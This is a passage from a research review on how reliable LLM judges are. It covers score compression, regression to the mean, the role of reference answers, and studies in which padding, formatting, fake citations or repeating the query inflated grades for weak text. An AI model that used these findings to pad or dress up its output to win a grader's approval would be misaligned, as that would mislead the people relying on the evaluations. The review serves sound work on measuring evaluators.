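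If we group the same scores by the judge's rating instead, the bias reverses. The judge gave a 1 to two responses, and the human gave those a 1 and a 3, so the judge now seems to underrate bad responses by a point on average.

The same result holds in general. Write the human rating as h = q + e and the judge's score as j = q + f, where q is the true quality and e and f are independent errors that average zero. The straight line that best predicts j from h has the slope

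cov(h, j) / var(h) = var(q) / [var(q) + var(e)]

where var is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and cov the covariance. The slope is below 1 whenever the human ratings contain any error, and the result is a flatter line, just as with compression. In terms of quantities that a study can observe, the expected judge score is

E(j | h) = j̄ + r × (s_j / s_h) × (h − h̄)

where r is the correlation, s_j and s_h are the standard deviations, and the bars mark averages. With both means at 3, equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5, a response that humans rated 1 has an expected judge score of 3 + 0.5 × (1 − 3) = 2.

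The judge's error, f, does not appear in the first formula. A noisier judge has a lower correlation with the human ratings, but its scores are also more spread out, and the two effects cancel. The artefact comes entirely from error in the human ratings, so averaging more raters per response shrinks it. Averaging three raters like the one in the example raises the slope from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the expected judge score for a response rated 1 from 2 to 1.5. With nine raters, that expected score is 1.2.

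Regression to the mean also cannot shift the average score over all responses, because overrating at the low end cancels underrating at the high end. So it doesn't explain the inflated overall averages of Tiwari's LLaMA-3-8B judge or of the small models in the search test.

Results that first select responses by their human label, such as the true negative rate, are more exposed to errors in those labels. Jain and colleagues' experts marked 453 of 5,973 feedback items as invalid. If they had wrongly rejected just 1% of the truly valid items, about 55 of the 453 would really be valid, and a perfect judge would have a true negative rate of only 88%. For a perfect judge's rate to fall to 25%, the experts would have had to wrongly reject about 6% of the valid items. Experts are unlikely to make that many mistakes, so the judges probably did miss much of the bad feedback, but even a low rate of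 expert error can distort the figure because bad items were so rare.

### The same trap in medicine

Medical statisticians have known about this problem for decades. In *Comparing methods of measurement*, Bland and Altman (1995) used 200 pairs of blood pressure readings, one from the finger and one from the arm, the standard method. The difference (finger minus arm) had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading, as if the finger device read too high at low pressures and too low at high ones. The same difference had a correlation of +0.44 with the finger reading. Both correlations were statistically significant.

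They also worked out how large a false trend to expect. If two measurements have the same spread and no real trend separates them, the correlation between their difference and the standard measurement is

−√[(1 − r) / 2]

For the blood pressure data, where r was 0.83, this gives −0.29. With a correlation of 0.5, typical of the essay judges, it gives −0.5. So a plot of a judge's errors against single human ratings will usually slope clearly downward even if the judge is unbiased.

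Bland and Altman recommend plotting the difference between the two measurements against their average. In the eight-response example, this removes the trend, because the responses with an average of 2 include one that the judge overrated by two points and one that it underrated by two points, as do the responses with an average of 4.

Bland and Altman point out that their plot tilts if one measurement is much noisier than the other, because noise adds to the spread. For the same reason, a narrow range of judge scores does not prove compression. *MAGIC* (2025), a study of automated essay scoring, found that Gemma 3 12B's scores stayed close to the mean on essays for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, while human scores used the full range. Compression could explain this, but a lot of random error in the human scores would also make them more spread out than the essays' true quality. Bland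 and Altman suggest measuring each method's noise by repeating it, but this works less well for an LLM judge, which may make the same mistake every time.

### How much of the essay result is regression?

We can roughly estimate how much regression to the mean would contribute to the pattern in the Portuguese essays. Sunkavalli's figures imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points. If the scores follow a normal curve, the weakest fifth averages about 250 points below the mean and the strongest fifth about 250 above it. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal spreads, the judges' scores for these groups should average only half as far from the judges' own mean, so the judges would overrate the weakest fifth by 125 points and underrate the strongest by 125. The judges also scored essays 88 points lower than the human raters on average, which brings the expected differences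 to +37 and −213. The reported differences were +62 and −216.

So regression and a constant severity could account for nearly the whole pattern, but only if the human scores were so noisy that two independent markers would also have had a correlation of only 0.5. The trained raters of the English essays agreed more closely, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.77. If the Portuguese scores had a reliability of 0.7, regression would explain about 75 of the 125 points at each end, and the other 50 would be real compression. We can't tell how much is regression because each essay has only one set of marks.

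The English essays allow a better test because each has two independent human scores. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first rater's score and measured each judge's error against the second rater's score. The lowest group still contains many essays that the first rater underrated, but the second rater's errors did not affect which essays are in it. In the eight-response example, a second human rater would give the responses that the first rated 1 an average of 2, the same as the judge's average, so the apparent overrating disappears. If a judge really compresses the scale, its error will still fall from the weak essays to the strong ones.

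The results were mixed. A negative slope in the table means the judges' scores fell further below the second rater's as the essays got better.

| Essay set | Average error of the 11 judges, as a share of the scale | Median slope of the error | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24% | −0.72 (scale spans 5 points) | Compression, in all 11 judges |
| 2 | −14% | No consistent slope | None |
| 7 | −31% | −3.28 (scale spans 12 points) | Compression, in all 11 judges |
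| 8 | −8% | +2.04 (scale spans 25 points) | The reverse |

So regression to the mean does not fully explain the compression on sets 1 and 7. On set 8, which consists of long narratives, the judges were harsher on the weak essays than on the strong ones. This analysis was exploratory, and four essay sets are too few to show which kinds of writing produce which pattern, but they do show that compression is not universal.

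The judges were harshest on the two sets with compression, so the compression may be partly a floor effect. If a judge scores most essays a quarter of the scale too low, its error on the weakest essays has to be smaller because their scores can't go below the minimum. The judges may therefore have underrated the weak essays on these sets by less than the others, rather than overrated them.

### Newer judges, still too low

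In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found severity and compression together in judges from the second half of 2026. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, their makers' faster, cheaper models, on several public datasets with human ratings. One dataset contains 258 essays by school students learning English. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, including grammar and vocabulary.

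The judges scored responses too low, Gemini by an average of 0.54 levels, DeepSeek by 0.93 and Luna by 1.04. They rarely gave a 4 or 5, though these scores made up a quarter of the human ratings. Humans rarely gave a 1, doing so in only 11 of 3,096 ratings, while Luna did so in 376 of 1,548.

Comparing slopes can test whether the judges compress the scale. When Rao and Callison-Burch predicted one human rater's score from the other's, the slope was 0.50, which is regression to the mean between two people. The judges' slopes use the average of the two raters, which is less noisy. Against that average, a third rater of the same quality would have a slope of about 0.67 (2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between two raters). Gemini's slope was 0.44 and the other two judges' were lower, so all three compressed the scale by more than noise in the human ratings can explain.

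Even so, Gemini scored essays in the lowest of three bands 0.59 levels too low, and those in the highest band 1.09 levels too low. About 0.2 of each figure comes from how the researchers rounded the human averages, so the weakest essays were still underrated by about 0.4 levels. On a plot of Gemini's scores against human scores, the points follow a flatter slope than the diagonal and fall below it over nearly the whole range.

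The two errors need different corrections. Adding one level to every score raised Gemini's share of exact matches from 30% to 60%, and Luna's from 14% to 47%. The two human raters matched each other 51% of the time. But adding a constant doesn't change the slope, except through scores that hit the end of the scale.

As they did on essays, all three judges averaged below the human raters on five of the study's six sets of chatbot replies, dialogues and answers to questions, which were rated on graded scales. On replies from AI assistants, they were 0.26 to 0.48 levels too low. The larger models tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also gave scores that were too low on the same datasets. On two other sets, which used yes-or-no criteria, the direction of the error varied by judge.

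One explanation is that the human raters applied standards that the judges' instructions did not mention. For example, the essay raters were used to marking students who were still learning English, and may have expected less of them. A comparison of two sets of chatbot dialogues also suggests this. The judges were given the same description of an "engaging" reply for both sets, but scored at least 0.7 levels below the humans on one and at most about 0.3 below on the other. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving judges the missing standards, and a general tendency among judges to avoid top marks would also fit much of the evidence.

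The direction of the error can differ between similar exams. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that two Gemini models scored ninth-grade essays lower than human graders did, but not twelfth-grade essays.

### Strict marking against an official answer

When a judge has an official answer to compare with, it may reject good responses far more often than it accepts bad ones. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety law, along with the agency's replies. GPT-4o answered the questions and then judged each answer, given the question and the agency's reply. It had to return 1 if the answer was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the official one, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers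 also rated the answers and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88).

The table shows the results as percentages of all answers.

| | Humans accept | Humans reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2 | 0.9 |
| Judge rejects | 10.8 | 27.1 |

In the legal test, GPT-4o wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%. Its true negative rate was therefore 97% (27.1/28.0), and its true positive rate was 85% (61.2/72.0). Its labels would put the share of acceptable answers at 62%, ten points below the human figure, even though it was judging its own answers. The pattern was reversed for feedback on student programs, where the judges also included GPT-4o and most of them accepted nearly all the good items and most of the bad ones.

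The judge was too strict overall, apparently because it treated the agency's reply as the complete standard. Many of the official replies were short, and Chae and colleagues found that the judge tended to mark an answer wrong for giving more specific detail than the official one. It also rejected some answers that were consistent with the facts but less complete. The few bad answers it accepted tended to be generic ones that left out something essential, such as the name of the responsible ministry. A judge can therefore be too strict overall and still miss particular kinds of errors.

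The human raters were the researchers, not fire-safety lawyers, but they had the official answers and the relevant laws to consult. Their ratings would have to be wrong often, and in the same direction, to change whether the judge appears strict or lenient.

### Hate speech

Judges can also judge human-written text more harshly than people do. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate social media comments with a questionnaire that thousands of people had already used. Its ten questions range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide, and the last is whether it is hate speech. Four of the models were closed (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and five had downloadable weights (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5).

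To separate the rater from the comment, the study used a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It describes how likely a rater is to choose one answer over the next milder one:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability of answer k, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how extreme the question is, α is the rater's own threshold and τ_k is the extra step needed to reach answer k. A rater with a low α flags comments readily. (Sachdeva and Boudol call α "severity", so in their paper a *low* severity means flagging more.)

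All nine models had a lower threshold than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily. Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain this, because the comparison used 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each, enough to average out nearly all of the random error. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds, with a correlation of 0.52.

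Each model's threshold varied widely between questions. Every model was especially quick to call a comment hate speech, compared with its overall threshold, but most were slower to agree that a comment dehumanised its target or called for violence or genocide. In the largest disagreements that Sachdeva and Boudol examined, the models seemed to read the extreme questions more literally than people did and to apply the hate speech label more broadly. All nine models also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall thresholds would predict, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

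## Do judges accept wrong answers because they do not know the right one?

Shifting or rescaling scores won't correct a judge that misses particular errors, so it matters why it misses them. One possible reason is that a judge that can't work out the right answer has little chance of noticing that a fluent answer is wrong. The evidence supports much of this explanation. Judges agree with experts far less on questions they can't answer themselves, and giving them a correct reference answer restores most of the agreement. But some judges can solve a problem and still misgrade answers to it, and others reject good responses when they lack the relevant knowledge.

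### Why ignorance should hurt most on bad responses

If judges guess because they don't know the answer, the guessing model that Thakur and colleagues fitted to trivia judges shows how this affects their accuracy. Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share s of the questions and marks responses to those correctly. It marks the rest by how plausible they look, and accepts a share a of them whether they are right or wrong. Its true positive rate is then s + (1 − s)a, and its true negative rate is s + (1 − s)(1 − a). Take a = 0.9, since answers from language models usually look plausible. A judge that knows 70% of the answers has a true positive rate of 97% and a true negative rate of 73%. If it knows only 30%, the true positive rate falls to 93% and the true negative rate to 37%. Nearly all of the lost accuracy is on wrong responses, much as in Jain and colleagues' test of feedback on student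 programs.

The prediction depends on a being high and on the judge having no answer of its own. A judge with a confident but wrong answer would instead reject correct responses and accept those that share its mistake, so both rates would worsen.

### Judging questions the judge got wrong

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had the same models answer questions and then judge answers to them. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 responses received three human verdicts. Annotators marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

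Five of the models then served as judges. Each marked the responses with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The table gives their agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) in pointwise scoring, split by whether the judge had itself answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Own | Human | Judge was wrong: no reference | Own | Human |
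|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges did much worse on the questions they had answered incorrectly, and Phi-4 did barely better than chance. The human-written reference raised every judge to at least 0.56 on those questions.

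On the questions it had failed, GPT-4o marked responses poorly because it lacked the answers. A human reference raised its kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on the same responses, so they were not too hard to mark. These questions are harder than the ones it had answered correctly, and the share of correct responses probably differs between the two groups, which by itself changes kappa. That may be why GPT-4o with a human reference scored higher on the questions it had failed.

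The pairwise test, in which every pair has one correct and one incorrect response, gave the same result. With no reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the others. With its own answer as the reference, the gap widened, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.16, presumably because a wrong reference led it to favour responses with the same mistake. With the human reference, the kappas were 0.92 and 0.83.

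A good reference can improve grading more than a stronger judge model can. In pointwise scoring, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached 0.54 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.56 on the rest. GPT-4o with its own answers as references reached 0.52 and 0.13, respectively.

A judge that knows the right answer can still grade responses badly. Yi 1.5 34B scored only 0.23 without a reference, even on questions it had answered correctly. In Zheng and colleagues' early maths test, GPT-4 also accepted many wrong answers that it rejected once it was given its own solution. Some judges apparently assess a response without first solving the problem. Prompting them to solve it first may help, but only when their solution is right.

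The reference also has to be right, which matters more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together reached a kappa of 0.69 when given human references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers, which experts had checked. They reached 0.46 with no reference and only 0.21 with a subtly wrong one, which was worse than with the reference for an unrelated question (0.50). Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

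### Which way does the error go?

In Krumdick and colleagues' experiments, human reference answers reduced both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so the results don't show that ignorance leads only to leniency. However, the judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, especially when they had no reference or only their own answer as one. A model is likely to miss an error when judging if it makes the same error when answering.

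Kranti and Vajjala (2026) provide more direct evidence of leniency in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Working in three languages, they first tested each judge's knowledge of the task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference answer, the judges tended to mark wrong answers as correct. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings.

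A reversed verdict isn't necessarily better, but human labels for a subset of the answers generally agreed with the changes. The judges had therefore probably overrated the answers in most of the reversals. The 85% figure is the most extreme result and shouldn't be read as a typical rate.

An earlier study, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), found that models could judge answers accurately by comparing them with a reference, even when they had answered the question wrongly themselves.

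### When the judge and the reference disagree

All of this assumes that the judge follows the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving 13 judges deliberately false references. They drew on four sets of general and science questions and replaced each true answer with either a random answer of the same type or a plausible wrong one. For example, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. The judges' task was to grade responses against the reference, so a response naming Bing Russell counted as correct.

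The table shows the percentage of responses matching a random false reference that five of the judges accepted.

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 32.1 | 74.2 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 50.6 | 14.7 | 75.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 98.2 | 94.4 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

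GPT-4o rejected most of these responses, although they matched the reference it was supposed to use. With the true references, its accuracy was at least 96% on every set. In the Bing Russell case, the judge wrote in its reasoning that the reference was incorrect.

With a reference set as faulty as MT-Bench's, a judge that overrules the reference would sometimes reach a better verdict, and Krumdick and colleagues saw a few cases of this. But a person may supply a reference because the facts have changed since the model was trained, and a judge that reverts to what it learned in training will then mark good answers as wrong.

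Some judges made the opposite error, accepting true responses even though they contradicted the false reference. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 77% of such responses and GPT-5 about 8%. These responses answered the question correctly, but a judge that relies on its own knowledge instead of the reference would also accept bad responses wherever that knowledge is out of date.

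This weakens the case for reference answers less than the table suggests, because a judge needs a reference most when its own answer is wrong. When Lee and colleagues looked at questions where the judge's answer differed from the true reference, the judges marked almost as accurately against the reference as against their own answer, so they did not override it much. This was an easier test because some of the differences were slight (GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism"). Still, judges overrode references most on well-known people and stable facts, which models tend to know well, and least on facts that change quickly.

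Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only partly. Its accuracy on SciQ fell by 49 points when the references were random false answers. An instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the loss to 34 points, but an instruction to reason step by step increased it to 66, apparently because reasoning gave the judge more opportunity to override an absurd reference. With plausible false answers, step-by-step reasoning helped on all four datasets.

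Newer reasoning models seem to largely avoid this failure, at least for short factual questions. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost up to 14 points with random references, compared with 49 for the ordinary version. Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem, which fits their comparisons of larger and smaller Qwen models but is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results.

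### When the missing piece is a document

Sometimes a judge misses an error because it lacks a source that general knowledge can't replace. A user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information, although one gave a price range per square foot. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, showed a judge the reply without the passages three times, and it found nothing wrong each time. When they added the passages, the judge caught the error.

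Kumar and colleagues tested judges on several public datasets, varying only what the judge could see and keeping the judge and prompt the same. On 1,100 claims with human labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document, not far above chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The best judge without the document did far worse than the worst judge with it, even though the judges' list prices differ by a factor of at least ten.

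The judges without sources were often too harsh. On news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash without the article flagged 93% of the sentences that contained an error but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and slightly fewer of those with errors, so the article helped only by reducing false alarms. The set-up probably encouraged the harshness, because the prompt listed types of defect to look for and a complaint counted if the judge made it in any of three runs. In the simple model above, the prompt may have lowered *a*, so that a judge with no evidence rejected almost everything, whereas another judge would have accepted it.

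A test with short factual questions suggests that a judge's own mistaken answer can also make it too harsh. Without source material, the judge flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. Seeing the question may have led the judge to form its own answer and grade the given one against it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

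On these short questions, where only one answer is right, the judge did best with a reference answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.919, compared with 0.852 with the supporting passage and 0.645 with neither. Some of that advantage is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference, but the judge also caught slightly more wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the passage (85%).

On news summaries, the reference made the judge less accurate. When the judge had a good human-written summary instead of the article, its balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than when it had neither. Adding the reference to the article lowered accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged from 31% to 70%. A summary can be accurate and still include facts that the reference leaves out, and the judge apparently treated those facts as errors. Chae and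 colleagues saw something similar with GPT-4o, which marked down fire-safety answers for being more specific than the official reply.

The judge needs only a small amount of source material, but it has to be relevant. On answers based on retrieved passages, the judge found 91% of the errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, and 93% when given the full source. When given an unrelated document of similar length, it flagged more problems overall, and false flags rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

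The news result comes from one dataset and one judge, and a second model decided which complaints matched a real error. Kumar and colleagues also set thresholds for their predictions before running the tests, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met those thresholds. The comparison on the 1,100 claims is stronger evidence because it relies only on human labels and held for all three judges.

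### Do stronger judges remove the problem?

On questions that a model can solve by thinking, judges accept wrong answers mostly because they do not know the right one. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from existing datasets in 2024, pairing each right response with a wrong one. Judges did poorly on it at first, but the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026 scored between 64.5% and 96.4%.

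| Judge | JudgeBench pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both score above 95% on JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%, so the benchmark is close to solved. A 2024 finding that judges can barely recognise a correct answer no longer applies to the best models, but it still applies to some cheap ones. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, did little better than GPT-4o. This matters because cheap models are the natural choice for judging thousands of responses.

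The models being evaluated have also improved, and they now attempt tasks whose results are much harder to check. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) covers 3,808 tasks that require a model to call software tools in the right order. A judge that isn't shown the correct sequence of calls must infer it from the request and the tool descriptions. On the hard tasks, all the judges levelled off at 77–82% accuracy, regardless of size. Showing them the correct sequence sometimes reduced their agreement with the reference verdicts, while giving them a structured list of criteria raised it by up to 6.5 points.

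*AgentHorizon* (2026) tests how well judges can tell whether a model completed a long task on a computer. GPT-5.5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 80.9% when it could use tools to inspect the record of the task and 68.6% when it couldn't. With tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 76.0%. Tools lowered the score of the smaller Qwen 3.6 27B from 77.6% to 70.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a failed attempt that GPT-5.5 rejected, and it rejected a successful one, claiming that a folder was in the wrong place.

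These results broadly fit the explanation that judges err because they don't know the right answer, since checking a long task can be nearly as hard as doing it. But they don't show that the remaining errors are mainly wrong acceptances, because accuracy and balanced accuracy both combine wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

### Tasks with no reference answer

Much of what people want judged has no reference answer. Questions in a live system are new, and at an hour per question, writing references for all of them is impractical. If the system answered from a document, people can give the judge that document instead. Otherwise, they can write references for a sample of questions and check how much the references change the judge's verdicts. Kranti and Vajjala recommend doing this before relying on a judge without references.

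Other tasks have too many good answers for one to serve as the standard. MT-Bench asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and a reference post would not help much in judging another one. Law exams fall in between, because sound solutions can differ a lot in wording while making the same legal analysis. *GPBam* (2026), a set of German public law exams, gives its three judges a reference solution but also checks how they use the scale by having them score three answers for every case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The last two deserve very low marks, so a judge that scores them generously is too lenient.

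Advice is even harder to judge, because a response can be bad for what it leaves out. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a request to predict a person's credit score from a short profile. The model replied with a score range and no explanation or warning. The judge rated the English reply safe and its Hindi translation unsafe, and the human annotator agreed with the unsafe rating. Although the judge was instructed to look for missing warnings and needed no hidden fact to notice them, it overlooked them in several cases of this kind, including hiring decisions and visa extensions.

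Some disagreements between judges may have no right answer for them to know. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked judges to compare two home-workout plans. All 19 judges found plan B more specific, and the 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight all found plan A more insightful, yet the 19 split 8 to 11 on which plan was better overall. Across the dataset, pairs of judges that preferred different responses still agreed on 86% of such individual qualities. They agreed much less on which response had the more correct final answer (66%) or was more factually accurate (64%). Part of that drop is expected, because judges that disagree about correctness will often prefer different responses as a result. The drop still suggests that a reference answer would settle some of these disputes, though it could not settle the one about the workout plans.

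## Can style, length and familiar wording raise the score of weak text?

Good responses tend to be longer, tidier and better sourced than bad ones, so a judge that can't assess the content can still do better than chance by relying on style. Relying on style also raises the score of a bad response that looks like a good one. In experiments that change the style and keep the content fixed, most judges score weak text too highly because of its length, formatting or citations. The effect is much smaller for the strongest judges tested than for small or old ones.

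Style should matter most when a judge has little other evidence of quality. Suppose 60% of good responses cite a source and only 30% of bad ones do. A citation then doubles the odds that a response is good. If half of all responses are good and the judge has no other evidence, a citation raises the chance that a response is good from 50% to 67%. If the judge has already found an error that puts the odds at 50 to 1 against, the citation raises the chance only from 2% to 4%. A perfectly calibrated judge would therefore rely on style when it can't determine the right answer, but a judge that still relies on style after correctly interpreting the content is biased.

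### Goldfish

Yu and colleagues tested whether judges respond to a query's meaning or just its words. They took passages that both the human assessors and the judge had graded as non-relevant, and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", they used three different sentences:

- a statement that "orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger throughout their lives, which answers the query without using its words
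- a statement that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping, which uses the words but answers nothing
- the query itself

When the real answer was added to an off-topic passage, most of the four judges gave it a 1 or a 2 on the scale from 0 to 3, and rarely a 3. Those grades aren't clearly wrong, because the rest of the passage was still off topic. Adding the sentence about word grouping should have left the grade at 0. Qwen-3-8B mostly kept it there, but Gemma-3-4B graded these passages about as highly as the ones with a real answer. When the added sentence was just the query, Gemma-3-4B gave most of the passages the top grade, while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B changed their grades much less.

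Human assessors didn't grade the altered passages, but the top grades were almost certainly wrong, because a query doesn't contain its own answer. Since every passage started at 0, random changes could only raise the grades. That might explain a few of the higher grades, but not why Gemma-3-4B reacted much more strongly to the bare query than to an actual answer.

Answers with no content have sometimes scored well outside search too, for example with some of the weaker judges in Thakur and colleagues' trivia test.

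### The same passage, longer or shorter

Yu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite passages in the active voice, in the passive voice, as a summary and as an expanded version. They kept only the rewrites that Gemini judged to have the same meaning as the original.

The active and passive versions had nearly the same effect on the grades. Summarizing passages consistently lowered their grades. Expanding them raised the grades of passages the judge had first graded low, but sometimes lowered the grades of highly relevant ones.

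Part of the expansion result may be regression to the mean. The researchers grouped passages by the judge's first grade, so those that started at 0 could only go up and those that started at 3 could only go down. Comparing the expanded versions with the summaries avoids this problem because both start from the same groups, and the difference between them suggests that length affects the grade. But a summary can drop the detail that the query asks about, and the only check against this came from the model that wrote the summaries.

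### Length, formatting and false authority

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CALM, a set of tests for 12 possible biases in LLM judges. In most of the tests, a judge compares two answers, then compares them again after another model has altered one of them or the instructions. The other model might, for example, pad an answer without improving it or cite a book that doesn't exist. Ye and colleagues reported how often the verdict stayed the same after an alteration, and how often it stayed the same when they repeated the comparison unchanged. The difference between the two rates is a rough estimate of the alteration's effect.

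By this measure, padding changed an extra 2% of GPT-4o's verdicts, 5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 11% of Qwen2-72B's. Fake citations changed an extra 1% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, 5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, 14% of GPT-4o's and 24% of ChatGPT's. Invented web addresses had less effect than invented quotations or books.

These figures count changes in either direction, so not every change is overrating. Some judges disliked very long answers. The citation test had only 150 pairs, and they were closer in quality than the pairs in the padding test. Ye and colleagues suggest that this closeness made the verdicts easier to change. That fits the arithmetic above, where style matters most when the other evidence is weak.

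A later benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, tests whether features such as length or attractive formatting can lead a judge to choose the worse response. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with pairs of responses for which people had chosen the better one. A model rewrote each pair so that the worse response gained one of these features and the better one lost it. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the better response was still better. The table shows the percentage of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

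| Judge | Length | Formatting | False authority | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 10.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 28.2 | 35.3 |

The first four judges are far more robust than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fake authority no longer changes their verdicts very often, but length and formatting still do. Some models trained specifically for judging were less robust than any judge in the table. Length reversed 74% of Auto-J-13B's correct verdicts, and fake authority reversed 63% of Prometheus-7B's.

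The percentages overstate the harm, though, because they leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Across the benchmark's 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 of 4,504 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 5 points for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 and 22 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Many of the strong judges' reversals were probably on pairs where they had no firm preference, so almost any rewriting could have changed the verdict.

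*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer judges. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a subtly flawed one to each of about 2,100 questions. The researchers then made two altered versions of each pair, one with more polished wording and one with the flawed answer about twice as long. On the full set, most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most measures. The table covers the 245 hardest pairs, selected because at least one judge had got them wrong. It shows how often a judge chose the correct answer in both the plain and the altered version.

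| Judge | Plain and polished | Plain and padded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% | 70.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 20.4% |

Both columns include the plain version, so a lower figure on the right suggests that padding misled the judge more than polishing did. Padding the wrong answer misled Llama 3.3 70B badly but made little or no difference to the Claude and Gemini models.

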